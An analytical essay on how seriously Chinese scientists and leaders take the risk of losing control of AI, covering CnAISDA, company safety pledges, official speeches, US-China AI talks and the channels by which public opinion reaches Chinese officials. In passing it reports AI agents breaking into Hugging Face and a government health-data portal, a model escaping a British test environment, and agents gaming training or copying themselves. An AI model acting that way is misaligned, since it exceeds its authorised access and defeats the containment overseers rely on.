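A list of outspoken scientists can't show what most researchers think, because worried people are more likely to speak. Suppose China has 1,000 senior AI researchers, and 200 of them fear a catastrophe. If 10% of the worried researchers and 1% of the others give speeches about extreme risks, there will be 20 worried speakers and eight unworried ones. Worried researchers would then make up about 71% of the speakers but only 20% of all senior researchers.

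Political and commercial pressure could have the opposite effect, making worry about AI look less common than it is. A worried engineer might keep quiet because their employer is about to release a model, or because officials want good news about AI. Nobody can correct for either bias without knowing who stays silent and why.

Singer and colleagues judge that the scientists behind the China AI Safety and Development Association hold a minority position in Chinese AI policy circles, which focus on development and competitiveness. This judgement is based on dozens of interviews, but it concerns people who work on policy rather than the engineers who train models, who seldom give speeches.

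A Chinese university could answer much of this with a modest, anonymous survey in Chinese. It would need a random sample of people who publish AI research or build models in China. It should ask how likely they think loss of control is, and by when, rather than what worries them most. With 600 replies, the margin of error would be about four percentage points, though a low response rate could introduce a larger error.

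### The China AI Safety and Development Association

The worried scientists have had more success in building an institution than in measuring support for their views. Britain and the US set up AI safety institutes in late 2023, and several Chinese panellists at a BAAI conference in June 2024 were enthusiastic about China having one too. Groups in Beijing and Shanghai then appeared to compete to become China's institute. China ended up with a network that included many of the main candidates, so the government didn't have to choose between them.

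The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) debuted in February 2025, alongside an international AI summit in Paris. Fu Ying, the former vice foreign minister, announced it. Its members include Tsinghua University, BAAI, Shanghai AI Laboratory and two research bodies under the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology. Yao, Xue and Zeng are among its leaders. Its telephone number and address are at Tsinghua.

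The association's main purpose is to represent China in talks about AI safety and to advise the government. A document from the launch calls for scientists and governments to agree on red lines and set early warning thresholds for AI that might threaten human existence. At the launch, Fu also defended open-source models, which anyone can download and modify, arguing that openness makes faults easier to find. Bengio, however, has warned that releasing increasingly powerful models this way could be catastrophic. Chinese companies are among the leading developers of open models, so the association's safety concerns may conflict with the country's commercial interests here.

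In June 2025 Singer and colleagues could find no dedicated staff, research teams or budget at CnAISDA, whereas the British institute had started with £50 million a year and more than 100 staff. The association's website was only in English. "Safety" comes before "Development" in its English name, but the order is reversed in Chinese, which may reflect what each audience wants to hear.

In July 2025 CnAISDA hosted the World AI Conference's first plenary session on AI safety, according to Concordia AI's *Special Edition*. CnAISDA seems to have done little in public since. When China proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* predicted that the new body would replace CnAISDA as the country's main institution for AI safety governance. The organization launched in Shanghai in July 2026 with 29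 founding signatories, Asia Society reported.

CnAISDA's members have remained active under their own names. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, one of the two ministry bodies, invited companies to register for its 2026 safety assessments, according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*. CnAISDA's short public record is therefore a poor measure of how much safety work its members do.

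### What companies have promised and published

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, leading AI developers pledged to publish safety frameworks that set risk thresholds and describe what the company would do if a model crossed them. Zhipu was the only Chinese company to sign at the time, and Carnegie Endowment (2025) called the absence of the others a substantial limitation. Two more, 01.AI and MiniMax, signed in Paris in 2025.

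Far more companies signed a Chinese version, published by the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance, an industry group guided by the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology. The 17 signatories included DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent. A company may find it hard to refuse an invitation from a group so close to its regulator, so the signatures are better evidence of the government's wishes than of executives' fears.

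AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* reports that none of the Chinese companies that signed the Seoul pledge had fulfilled it by the summer of 2025. Compliance elsewhere was patchy too. DeepSeek was missing from a second round of the Chinese commitments. Shanghai AI Laboratory, which isn't a company, produced the most detailed framework. It worked with Concordia AI on a process for managing extreme risks and published test results with the framework.

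Companies have disclosed more since 2024. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China*, a newsletter, reported several new steps in September and October 2026.

| Company | In 2023–24 | In autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Zhipu | Described training to prevent harmful and toxic content | Released its model GLM-5.3 in stages |
| DeepSeek | Said it aimed to align AI with human values, but reported no safety benchmarks | Worked on stopping AI agents from gaming their training |
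| ByteDance | Its researchers published papers on making models forget dangerous knowledge | Set up a safety department |
| Moonshot | – | Limited its Kimi model's use in cyberattacks |
| Alibaba and Tencent | Published reports that discussed the risks of advanced AI | – |
| Ant Group | Said almost 20% of its large-model technical staff worked on ethics | – |

The entries for 2023–24 come from *The State of AI Safety in China*, which found no way to verify Ant's figure. A dash means only that neither source describes a step by that company in the period.

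The newer steps are more substantial than a pledge, because a company that limits what its model will do can lose customers. But they mostly concern misuse by people. In May 2026 Concordia AI found in its own testing that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control was stagnating. By August its risk indices had risen severalfold, and several models had crossed a key threshold. Concordia has earned consulting fees from companies in China, but says none of that work was connected with its 2024 report.

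### Counting safety papers

Research papers are another measure of interest, since a paper takes more effort than a signature. *The State of AI Safety in China* counted an average of nearly 15 Chinese papers a month on the safety of advanced AI in the six months to May 2024, up from six a month in the previous seven months. This count is two and a half years old, and the number has probably grown since.

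The increase doesn't necessarily mean that a larger share of researchers had become worried. The count covered only papers on the largest models and on AI for science. All research on large models was growing quickly after ChatGPT, so safety papers could have more than doubled without becoming a larger share of it.

Only 11 research groups had a senior author on at least three of the papers, and most of these groups were at universities in Beijing and Shanghai. Alignment was the most popular topic, while few papers examined what goes on inside the largest models. Later research has covered subjects closer to loss of control, including the risk that AI agents will copy themselves, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23* from late 2025.

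Even a paper that belongs in the count may be weak evidence of what its authors fear. Several of the Chinese groups studied "unlearning", which makes a model forget something it has learned. A laboratory could use it to remove a model's knowledge of how to make a nerve agent or of what happened in Tiananmen Square.

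## What China's leaders have said and written into policy

Chinese leaders have insisted for years that AI must stay under control, but they now mean more by "control" than they once did. In 2017 Xi said the technology must always be "controllable", which, according to The Economist, meant that China should produce it at home, under the government's authority. In *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System* (2026), a speech at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, Xi said people must "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control".

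| When | Who | What they said or wrote |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Xi Jinping | AI must always be "controllable" |
| July 2023 | Zhang Jun, China's ambassador to the UN | AI must not turn into "a runaway wild horse" |
| July 2024 | The Party's Third Plenum | China needs oversight systems "to ensure the safety of artificial intelligence" |
| January 2025 | Ding Xuexiang, a vice premier, at Davos | "Reckless competition" between countries will bring a "gray rhino", an obvious danger that people ignore |
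| April 2025 | Politburo study session on AI | China needs early warning and emergency response systems |
| September 2025 | Second edition of the AI Safety Governance Framework | Preventing loss of control becomes a guiding principle |
| January 2026 | Xi, at a Politburo study session | Future technologies bring a risk of loss of control |
| July 2026 | Xi, in Shanghai | Governments need "measures to forestall loss of control" |

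The speakers and audiences of official warnings changed more than the level of alarm. Zhang was already blunt in 2023, when he told the UN Security Council that people needed "the ability to press the stop button at critical moments", according to MIRI. Xi's 2026 image of a "fine steed" that "gallops with both speed and stability" was milder. But Zhang was an ambassador addressing foreign governments, while Xi's audience in January 2026 was the Politburo, whose members run the country.

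It is unclear whether Xi's January warning was specifically about losing control of AI. The Economist described it as perhaps his first mention of a technical loss of control over frontier AI. Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies, a Berlin think tank, disagrees. In DigiChina's *Forum*, a collection of specialists' comments on the Shanghai speech, she writes that the January session was about future technologies in general, and she counts July as Xi's first known mention of loss of control specific to AI. The press reported that Xi told senior Party members AI must not "spiral out of control," but these reports can't settle the question because outsiders see only official summaries of study sessions.

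The Third Plenum's clause on AI was short, but the Party explained it at greater length in official study materials, which Ng describes in *AI Policy in China*, a 2024 talk for Concordia AI. The materials call for preventing AI risks in advance and keeping them as small as possible. They group AI safety with cybersecurity, biosecurity and natural disasters, and refer favourably to European AI legislation and the international safety summits. Xi and other members of the Politburo Standing Committee co-edited them. The materials are better evidence of concern than Ding's speech at Davos, because officials in China study them and the Party had little to gain abroad from writing them.

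In Shanghai, Xi asked for "technological monitoring, early warning and emergency response systems". A similar request had already appeared in the official summary of the April 2025 Politburo session, though Xiaomeng Lu of Eurasia Group, a consultancy, cited the early warning system as one sign of a subtle but meaningful shift. Xi also distinguished between "inherent and secondary risks", which Arcesati thinks may show concern about flaws in the design of models, as opposed to the ways people use them.

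Every numerical promise in Xi's speech was about spreading AI. He said China would offer developing countries 5,000 places on training programmes and seminars over five years and help 30 countries use an AI system for weather warnings. In the passages on risk, he gave no numbers or deadlines and named no responsible agency.

### How to weigh a warning

A government's behaviour is evidence of its fears only if a government without them would probably have behaved differently. Almost any government will say it wants safe AI, but few would block a profitable model without a strong reason.

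Suppose an observer thinks there is a 50% chance that China's leaders are seriously worried about loss of control. Suppose also that worried leaders would give a speech like Xi's 90% of the time, and that unworried leaders would give one 60% of the time because it is also useful diplomacy. Hearing the speech should raise the observer's estimate to 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.6) = 60%.

Suppose worried leaders would publicly block a powerful model 30% of the time, and unworried leaders 3% of the time. News of a block would raise the estimated probability that leaders are worried from 50% to 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.03), or about 91%. Without such news, the estimate would fall only to 0.7 / (0.7 + 0.97), or about 42%, because even worried leaders would usually not block a model.

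The table applies this reasoning to the Chinese evidence, with the kinds that cost a government least at the top.

| Kind of evidence | Examples | What it shows about loss of control |
|---|---|---|
| Speeches to foreigners | Zhang at the UN, Ding at Davos, Xi in Shanghai | Explicit concern, but at almost no cost |
| Remarks to the Party | Politburo sessions of April 2025 and January 2026 | Somewhat stronger evidence, though only summaries are public |
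| Party decisions and plans | Third Plenum, AI Plus | The plenum promised oversight without naming the danger; AI Plus promotes adoption |
| Agreements with other countries | Incident channel with the United States | A practical step with few published details |
| Voluntary standards and guidance | AI Safety Governance Framework | The most detailed treatment, but not binding |
| Binding rules | Rules on recommendation algorithms, deepfakes and generative AI | Little, since they mostly concern social stability and data |
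| Budgets | No published figure for work on loss of control | Unknown |
| Refused deployments | Ban on OpenClaw in banks | Concern about agents, mainly over hacking and data leaks |

Warnings have tended to be weaker in more binding documents. In February 2024 a national standards committee told providers of generative AI to pay close attention to long-term risks, including deception, self-replication and self-modification, but gave them no concrete tests to run. That May, the committee began turning the document into a more authoritative national standard, and Ng reports that the first draft didn't specify those risks. The committee may have left them out because it thought them unimportant or because nobody had agreed on how to test for them. Soon afterwards, it discussed uncontrollable AI at length in the first edition of the Safety Governance Framework.

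Binding rules could change quickly, however. Developers already have to register their models and assess their safety before offering them to the public. Ng points out that regulators could use the same procedure to test whether a model helps people make biological weapons, and they could presumably add a test for loss of control too. A general AI law might go further. The government announced plans for one in 2023, and expert drafts included special requirements for the largest systems. But by 2024 a senior official of the national legislature seemed to prefer applying existing rules flexibly. Lu writes that as of July 2026, China still imposed modest requirements on foundation models, the general-purpose models that other products build on.

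The ban on OpenClaw, an AI agent, in banks and other sensitive sectors is the closest known case to a refused deployment. The agent was free, open-source and popular, which is much of what officials want from AI, but regulators feared that hackers could exploit it and that it might leak personal data or take over devices. The government then asked experts to propose safety standards and rules for how agents behave, The Economist reports. The ban is evidence that officials will restrict a useful product, but pensioners could still use OpenClaw at home, and there is no known case of the state holding back a Chinese model for fear that nobody could control it.

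Media reports in the summer of 2026 suggested that China might restrict access to some of its open-source models. Arcesati notes that the motive could be worry about what the models might do or about foreigners acquiring Chinese know-how.

How often officials repeat a theme is another clue. The State Council wrote in 2023 of "immense and unprecedented crises" facing humanity, but Gittings found that later official commentaries rarely returned to the subject. Officials have raised human control of AI more consistently. Xi spoke of it in Shanghai in July, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen in November.

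### AI Plus and the adviser's warning

China's plans for spreading AI are much more specific than its plans for controlling it. The 2025 AI Plus (AI+) plan sets adoption targets for 2027 and 2030. In November 2026, officials from the National Development and Reform Commission said the country would deepen the programme through 2030 to create new sources of growth, according to China Daily's *Use of AI to expand across industries* (2026). At the provincial level, Ng counted six governments with policies on AGI or large models by 2024, which mainly promoted development but also included provisions on ethics and safety testing.

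Provincial officials can show progress towards a target for AI use by counting the factories that have adopted AI. It is much harder to show progress towards keeping AI "always under human control", because even if nothing has gone wrong yet, that doesn't show AI is under control. Unless the central government defines what it wants, officials with limited time will probably work on the target they can measure.

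Premier Li Qiang, who ranks second in the Party, said at the 2025 Shanghai conference that finding a balance between development and security "urgently requires further consensus from the entire society", according to an AFP report on SpaceDaily.

An anonymous government adviser in Beijing told The Economist that if the Party had to choose, it would put its technological goals above everything else. The adviser said that winning the AI race is "life or death" for the Party. This is one person's prediction, made before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face and before Xi's Shanghai speech. It fits the plans well, but the OpenClaw ban suggests that "above everything else" is too strong, at least when a restriction does little to hurt China in its competition with America.

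The prediction is also consistent with leaders fearing AI. A leader might see a 5% chance that AI escapes control and a 50% chance that falling behind would leave China at America's mercy. Such a leader could take both dangers seriously and still refuse to slow down alone. An agreement that slowed both countries might look much more attractive, if China could check whether America was keeping to it.

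### Talking to Washington

China and the United States first held government talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. That November, Xi and President Biden agreed that people, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. After Trump returned to office, the two governments said at a 2025 leaders' meeting in Busan that they would pursue cooperation on AI, according to Xiao, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.*

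In Beijing in May 2026, Xi and Trump agreed to restart government talks on AI, but neither side publicized the agreement much at first. CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition* notes that neither government's summary of the meeting explicitly mentioned technology. China's Foreign Ministry announced the agreement on 19 May in reply to a question at its daily briefing. In the wording of Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026), the ministry described "constructive exchanges" on AI and an agreement to hold a dialogue.

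The talks became more concrete in September, when Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, proposed that the two countries alert each other to AI incidents (Stanciuc, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, 2026). The discussions left out American controls on chip exports. China's Commerce Ministry said the two sides had held their first AI dialogue under the mechanism for trade talks (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication*, 2026).

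During Xi's state visit to Washington days later, the governments agreed to hold another round of talks in November and to set up a channel for AI-related incidents, Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) reported. The White House called the talks a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). China's summary referred to jointly preventing the misuse and abuse of AI (Stan, 2026, *‘Always under human control’*).

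Kevin Rudd of the Asia Society told the Chinese state broadcaster CCTV that the channel was already running by early October. In mid-November, it was still unclear from public statements who would staff it or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). ChinaTechNews' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported that Bessent also expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release.

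Xi and Trump met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi said the two countries should prevent AI risks and keep AI under human control, according to a Russian-language Xinhua report. Bessent said afterwards that the leaders had agreed to involve humans in any major military action (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). He also said the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models was for American companies to stay ahead. That same week, Washington further restricted China's access to advanced chips. It isn't clear whether the promised November round took place separately from the leaders' meeting, or what it produced.

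The incident channel is only modest evidence that Chinese leaders fear catastrophe, because less worried leaders would also find it useful. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua's security centre argues that governments may find it hard to tell a technical malfunction from a deliberate attack. If a Chinese AI agent accidentally got into an American power company's network, Beijing would want to explain quickly that it wasn't an attack, whatever it thought about extinction. Her colleague Sun Chenghao is more directly concerned with advanced AI, and lists loss of control among the dangers that neither China nor the United States can manage alone.

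How China uses the channel will be better evidence than the channel's existence. To report an incident with one of its own models, China would have to admit a failure to its main rival. Moonshot's model escaped a British test environment in August, before the channel existed, so that incident doesn't show how China would use it.

### Catastrophe, diplomacy or political control

Some of the evidence suggests that leaders fear AI escaping human control. Xi used *shikong*, the same term that Chinese media used for the Hugging Face break-in. The warnings in Party documents and study sessions had a domestic audience, so diplomacy can't fully explain them. But Arcesati doubts that Xi's speech shows concern about alignment as international AI safety researchers understand it. The day before the speech, the Party's leading theory journal had published an essay that seemed to treat human control more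 broadly, as preserving people's judgement and power in an age of AI. Someone could share that concern while thinking a machine takeover was unrealistic.

Diplomacy better explains the place and timing of Xi's speech. It accompanied the launch of the World AI Cooperation Organization, which Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China describes as a deliberate counterweight to Western-led bodies. In the same paragraph as his call for human control, Xi urged countries to oppose "overstretching the national security concept", an apparent reference to American technology restrictions. Lu thinks that China's leaders have more reason to address other countries' safety concerns now that Chinese models are close to the frontier. They want those countries to buy the models and accept China's leadership on AI rules.

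State media also used the dialogue to contrast China with America. A CCTV feature on the September agreement described AI failures in the US military and an OpenAI agent that had broken into an Australian government health-data portal. It presented the background as "AI doomsday" anxiety in American society. The examples were real news, but like the coverage of the Hugging Face break-in, they made the danger look like an American problem.

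The Party's desire for political control best explains the binding rules. The Economist reports, for example, that companies had to test their chatbots against long lists of banned words. On this reading, "controllable" AI is mainly AI that obeys the Party. But the same desire could also make the Party sincerely fear advanced AI. It tries to supervise every newspaper and labour group, and it would lose control of any AI system that its developers couldn't switch off.

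These motives are compatible, so a sentence about human control could reflect all three. They would, however, lead to different policies:

| If leaders mainly wanted... | They would probably... | What they have done so far |
|---|---|---|
| To prevent catastrophe | Require tests for loss of control and delay models that failed | Issued voluntary guidance, with no known refusal |
| Diplomatic influence | Warn foreigners loudly and do little at home | Warned foreigners, but also raised AI risks inside the Party |
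| Political control | Test what models say and who can use them | Made such tests compulsory |

China's leaders were probably concerned with political control first, found warnings about advanced AI useful in diplomacy, and have grown more worried about losing control of AI as the systems have improved. That worry seems real enough to have produced guidance and talks, but there is little sign that it has changed how fast China develops its most capable models.

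### What remains hidden

Nobody outside the leadership knows how likely Xi thinks a loss of control is, or whether other members of the Politburo agree. Sheehan told The Economist that it is hard to tell whether elites worry about the technology itself or about the public's growing anxiety. Either worry can lead to the same speech, but a leader worried only about public anxiety could respond with reassuring news coverage without making AI systems safer.

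Official texts don't show what Xi himself thinks about AI risk, because many people may have a hand in the wording. A speech would read the same whether an adviser proposed a phrase about loss of control and Xi approved it without much thought, or Xi insisted on it over his officials' objections. Conversations with advisers may also be unrepresentative, because those who agree to meet foreigners may be more worried about AI than their colleagues.

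Private decisions could be stronger evidence than anything public of how seriously China's leaders take AI risk. Officials could phone a company and ask it to delay a model, and the company would have good reason not to disclose the request. They could also tell it to ignore a warning and release the model. The founders of Moonshot and MiniMax have recently briefed Premier Li on economic issues, but there is no public record of whether anyone in those meetings asked about the risk of losing control of their models.

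## How public opinion can influence policy without elections

Chinese citizens can't vote officials out, but officials still often do what citizens ask. *Sources of Authoritarian Responsiveness* (Chen, Pan and Xu, 2016) defines responsiveness as the extent to which officials meet people's demands. Accountability means somebody can punish officials who don't. If residents of Changsha complain about a broken street lamp and the district repairs it, the district is responsive. It still isn't accountable to them, because they couldn't dismiss its leader or make him explain himself if it ignored them.

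Officials are accountable mainly to their superiors. Distelhorst and Hou (2017), in *Constituency Service under Nondemocratic Rule*, point out that political authorities choose and promote mayors. A mayor may still help residents out of kindness, to avoid trouble, or because his superiors expect it. But he can stop when those reasons go away, and residents can't do much about it.

Elections don't guarantee that officials will answer citizens' questions. In *Street-Level Responsiveness of City Governments in China, Germany, and the United States* (2021), researchers asked the mayor's office in more than 6,000 cities how to start a business. Chinese and German cities answered 36–37% of the requests, while American cities answered 22%, although American voters can remove their mayors.

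### Six channels

Opinion can reach Chinese officials in at least six ways, and each has a point where it can fail.

| Channel | Who receives the message | Why they might act | Where it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Petitions and hotlines | Local petition offices, which forward it to the department concerned | Superiors grade them on speed and public satisfaction | The office can't overrule a department that refuses |
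| Online complaints | Local governments, regulators and other readers | Neighbours and superiors may be watching | Officials can hide a post, and censors can delete it |
| Comments on draft rules | The body writing the rule | It wants to find faults early | The drafters choose which comments to use |
| Delegates' proposals | Legislatures and advisory bodies, then government departments | Delegates offer expertise | Departments can decline |
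| Courts | Judges | The law may be on the complainant's side | The court can refuse the case |
| Fear of protest | Local officials, or national leaders if protests spread | Unrest threatens careers and the Party's control | Police can break up a protest without anyone addressing its cause |

Petition offices answer nearly everyone but solve far fewer problems. *Mechanical Responsiveness* (Hu, Gong and Zhao, 2025) analysed 861 online petitions from one district of a large Chinese city. The government solved the problem in 31% of cases, took up the complaint without necessarily solving it in 38%, and only replied in the remaining 31%. Many of the solved cases were just questions, such as how to get health insurance for a newborn. Without these, the share of solved cases falls to 23%. The share was lowest in a small category made up mainly of policy suggestions, which are the closest thing to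 an opinion on AI policy, where officials solved only three of 44 cases.

On one of the district's platforms, officials had to reply within seven days or face punishment, but the rule didn't cover what they said. When residents asked the government to dismantle chemical plants that gave off toxic gases, officials replied about renovating village houses. The district's annual completion rate was 91%, because officials counted a petition as complete once they had told the petitioner the outcome. The published petitions are also a favourable sample, because the district left out sensitive cases and those closely related to collective action. As a result, disputes over demolished homes hardly ever appeared.

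Complaints can have more effect when other people can see them. *Citizen Participation and Government Accountability* describes a national experiment in which researchers varied how citizens' appeals about polluting companies reached regulators or the companies. Public appeals to the regulator on social media cut later violations by 60%. Air pollution emissions fell by 12.4% and water pollution emissions by 3.8%. These appeals asked regulators to enforce an existing standard. Citizens can't make the same kind of complaint about loss of control of AI, because China has no binding standard on it for companies to break.

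Large numbers of complaints may also change local priorities. Jiang, Meng and Zhang (2019), in *From Internet to Social Safety Net*, studied more than 900,000 petitions on a major online platform, many of them from poorer rural and suburban areas. They linked petitioning to more attention to social welfare in the following year's government reports, and rural residents' complaints about money accounted for most of the link. This is better evidence of influence on policy than a polite reply, but it still concerns local welfare.

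Officials can also drown out complaints instead of deleting them. *The Art of Storytelling in Authoritarian Regimes* (2025) describes how verified official accounts flooded Weibo with positive posts when Shanghai residents criticised the city's COVID lockdown.

Public comment periods let people object before a rule takes effect. The Wilson Center's *Evaluating the Impact of Xi’s “Responsive Government” Reforms on Policy Deliberation* compares consultations on China's Charity Law in 2016 and 2023, and describes a shift under Xi from collecting views through community-based channels to collecting them from separate individuals. Individuals can tell a ministry that a clause won't work, but they are less able than an organised group to keep pressing the point if the ministry ignores them.

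Delegates to official bodies are better placed to raise a technical danger. *Expertise and Responsiveness in People's Political Consultative Conferences* finds that private entrepreneurs and professionals are no less likely than government officials to have their suggestions implemented. Zhu Songchun's speech on loss of control, for instance, did not need a public outcry to reach delegates of the top advisory body. However, this channel mostly conveys elite opinion. Truex has found that proposals in the national legislature match citizens' preferences to some extent, but that might only be because delegates care about the same things as everyone else.

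Courts are often a poor alternative when the dispute is with the government. Hu and colleagues describe a Mr Ruan, who complained that moving a nearby factory building had cracked his walls and caused a leak. The petition office inspected the house, declined the complaint and suggested that he sue. Courts may refuse such cases, and people who get a hearing find it hard to win.

### A vague hint of protest

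Chen and colleagues tested whether fear of protest influences officials by sending requests from a fictional citizen to 2,103 county governments through their websites. The citizen said that he and his wife had lost their jobs and had to support his sick mother and a son at school. He asked for help getting the minimum livelihood guarantee, a cash payment for people on very low incomes, which his residential committee had told him he wasn't eligible for.

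The researchers randomly assigned each county one of four versions. One contained only the request. Another added that people around him had the same problem and that, without help, "we'll try to figure out what we can do together". A third added that he would have to report the problem to higher officials, and the fourth added that he was a long-standing, loyal Party member.

| Added to the request | Any reply | Reply that anyone could read | Detailed information |
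|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 32% | 21% | 18% |
| Hint of collective action | 42% | 32% | 25% |
| Threat to tell superiors | 40% | 26% | 23% |
| Party loyalty | 36% | 25% | 18% |

The hint of collective action raised the reply rate by 10 percentage points, with a 95% margin of error of about six points. The threat to tell superiors raised it by eight points, and the difference between those two effects could easily be due to chance. The four-point effect of Party loyalty could also easily be due to chance.

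The first effect is surprisingly large given how mild the hint was. Most people who commented on the wording beforehand thought it was too weak to make any difference. Chen and colleagues avoided stronger terms, such as "collective action", partly for ethical reasons.

Of the two threats, only the hint of collective action clearly increased the number of public replies from officials. If several people are already unhappy, a public answer reaches all of them at once and takes less effort than finding each one. A private answer can deal with a single person who threatens to tell superiors, without spreading the bad news.

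Both effects may still come from accountability to superiors. A county leader might fear a protest because it would damage his career, or because it would make his job harder and disrupt his opportunities for corruption. The experiment can't separate these reasons. It also measured only whether officials gave information, not whether a real family would have received the money. Even with the hint, 58% of counties didn't reply.

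### Officials who want the letters to keep coming

Distelhorst and Hou found that city governments often help people who make no threats. In 2012 and 2013 they sent 1,225 requests through the "Mayor's Mailbox", an online service that nearly all of China's 336 prefecture-level governments had by 2014. Posing as unemployed people, migrant workers, entrepreneurs and graduates, among others, they asked about matters such as the minimum wage, business taxes and poverty relief. The cities gave helpful answers to 43% of the requests.

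In the county experiment, only about 26% of the requests without an added sentence received either detailed information or the contact details of a department that could help. Cities may have better-staffed offices than counties, but the city requests were also easier to answer, because they asked what the rules were, whereas the county requests asked for help after the official's colleagues had refused it.

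Cities gave better service where there was more social conflict and where industry and services dominated the economy. These are correlations, so they don't prove that conflict causes better service. Distelhorst and Hou argue that the state uses the letters to find out where policies are failing. If officials never helped, people would stop writing and the state would lose this information.

That gives leaders a reason to respond even when they don't fear an immediate protest, but it doesn't mean they will let citizens shape policy. *Conditional Receptivity to Citizen Participation* (Meng, Pan and Yang, 2017) surveyed 1,377 provincial and city leaders about their willingness to use citizens' suggestions when making policy. It used a list experiment, which was sensible because officials know they are supposed to say they listen to the people.

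Leaders who saw antagonism between the state and citizens were less willing to use suggestions from the internet, but no less willing to use those made through formal channels. Online anger about AI might therefore make leaders less inclined to take advice from the people posting about it, though they might still listen to a delegate who made the same point.

This can be consistent with the finding that a hint of protest produces more replies, because a county office can reply to an angry resident to calm them down without wanting their advice on policy. Meng and colleagues measured what leaders said they were willing to do, and even sincere leaders may not follow through.

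### Why national strategy is different

In the field experiments, ordinary people asked local governments for practical help. Each request came from an apparently identifiable person, and an official could answer it in a few minutes using existing rules. None of this is true of a request to delay China's most capable AI models until someone can show they are controllable.

A county government has no power to grant that request. It could forward the letter, but its superiors grade it on handling local problems, not on questioning national plans. Threatening to tell superiors also doesn't work on the Politburo, because it has none. Fear of unrest can still influence leaders at that level. If private reports show that laid-off workers are getting angry, leaders may change policy before anyone protests.

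### Centralisation under Xi

Most of these experiments took place before or early in Xi's rule, and officials may now have less freedom to respond. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *China’s Local Policymakers’ Strategic Adaptation to Political Centralization* (2024) argues that central direction and strict penalties have discouraged local officials from trying out solutions to local problems, and that officials focus instead on documenting that they followed procedure. The petition office in Hu and colleagues' study fits this pattern, since officials there had to reply on time whether or not they solved anything.

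Fu and Distelhorst's *Grassroots Participation and Repression under Hu Jintao and Xi Jinping* found less room for protest and activism under Xi, but official ways of taking part had survived. *Responsive Authoritarianism in China*, a review of the research, found early signs that the government was becoming less responsive, as well as forces working in the other direction.

The end of zero-COVID, China's policy of stamping out every outbreak with mass testing and lockdowns, is the best-known test of whether Xi's government still responds to public pressure. For most of 2022 it seemed not to. Shanghai officials tried a lighter approach in March and abandoned it under pressure from above when the virus kept spreading. *The A4 Movement* (Thornton 2023) cites a Bloomberg count of more than 4,000 local officials disciplined over outbreaks by May. Local officials therefore had much more to fear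 from an outbreak than from angry residents. Accountability to superiors, which helps people get replies to their letters, made officials less responsive to the public in this case.

Information also failed to move up the system. *Ignoring experts, China's sudden zero-COVID exit cost lives*, an Associated Press investigation carried by WISH-TV, reports that officials in the State Council wanted to debate the policy but didn't feel able to start the discussion.

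On 24 November 2022, a fire in a locked-down building in Urumqi killed ten people, according to the official count. Many people blamed the COVID restrictions for delaying the rescue. After late-night demonstrations, the city opened up some neighbourhoods on 26 November, according to the Associated Press' *China loosens some restrictions in Xinjiang after COVID-19 lockdown protests* (2022). Protests then spread to 21 provinces and more than 200 campuses, and zero-COVID was over by 8 December.

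Asia Society's *China's Political-Economy, Foreign and Security Policy* (2023) attributes the U-turn on COVID-19 policy to the protests. The Diplomat's *Decoding China's COVID-19 Policy U-Turn* (2023) objects that the government had begun to relax its rules in early November, before the protests started.

Pei (2023), in *The Sudden End of Zero-Covid*, calls the protests "important, albeit secondary". In his view, the policy was already failing against the more infectious Omicron variant, and its economic cost had become unbearable. Manufacturing had shrunk for four months in a row. Pei estimates that the policy added about 229 billion yuan ($33 billion) to health spending in 2022. The October Party congress was also over, so Xi had less reason to avoid a risky change. Pei thinks the protests affected when and how zero-COVID ended, turning a gradual exit into an abrupt one.

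How far the protests and economic damage brought forward China's reopening depends on when officials had originally planned to start. Reuters' *How China's new No.2 hastened the end of Xi's zero-COVID policy* reports that they had planned to reopen gradually towards the end of 2022 and declare a return to normality in March, but that Li Qiang, the incoming premier, sped this up because of the economic damage and the protests. On this account, the pressure may have moved the start by only a few weeks. *How political and economic pressure led to Beijing’s abrupt U-turn on zero-Covid* cites a health official who said reopening was due to begin only after the annual legislative meetings in March, which would mean the pressure moved it by about three months.

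Pei's reading fits the evidence best. The economy and the virus explain why the government wanted to change course, but they don't easily explain why it moved so fast. On 22 November, the government's pandemic task force was still promising to keep zero-COVID. Eight days later, a senior official signalled that the policy would end.

The protesters got a response but no accountability. Reuters' *Li Qiang* (2023) notes that Beijing hasn't publicly explained how it made the decision. Xi reportedly told a European leader that the protesters were "mainly students" frustrated after three years of the pandemic (Bermingham, *Chinese President Xi Jinping believes frustrated students are behind Covid protests*). At home, the Party's security chief called for a crackdown on "hostile forces". People also had no say in how the country reopened. Hospitals ran short of fever medicine, and even the official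 figures, which many people dispute, recorded nearly 60,000 hospital deaths in about five weeks.

### When opinion should matter for AI

This evidence suggests that four conditions make public opinion more likely to change AI policy. This is a hypothesis, since nobody has tested the conditions as a set.

People need to be able to see the harm, as they could with the polluting companies. There should also be identifiable victims, because somebody has to complain and officials have to know whom to satisfy. The risk of unrest should be high enough to worry officials, although the county experiment suggests that a small risk can be enough to get a reply. And the remedy should conflict little with what the state already wants.

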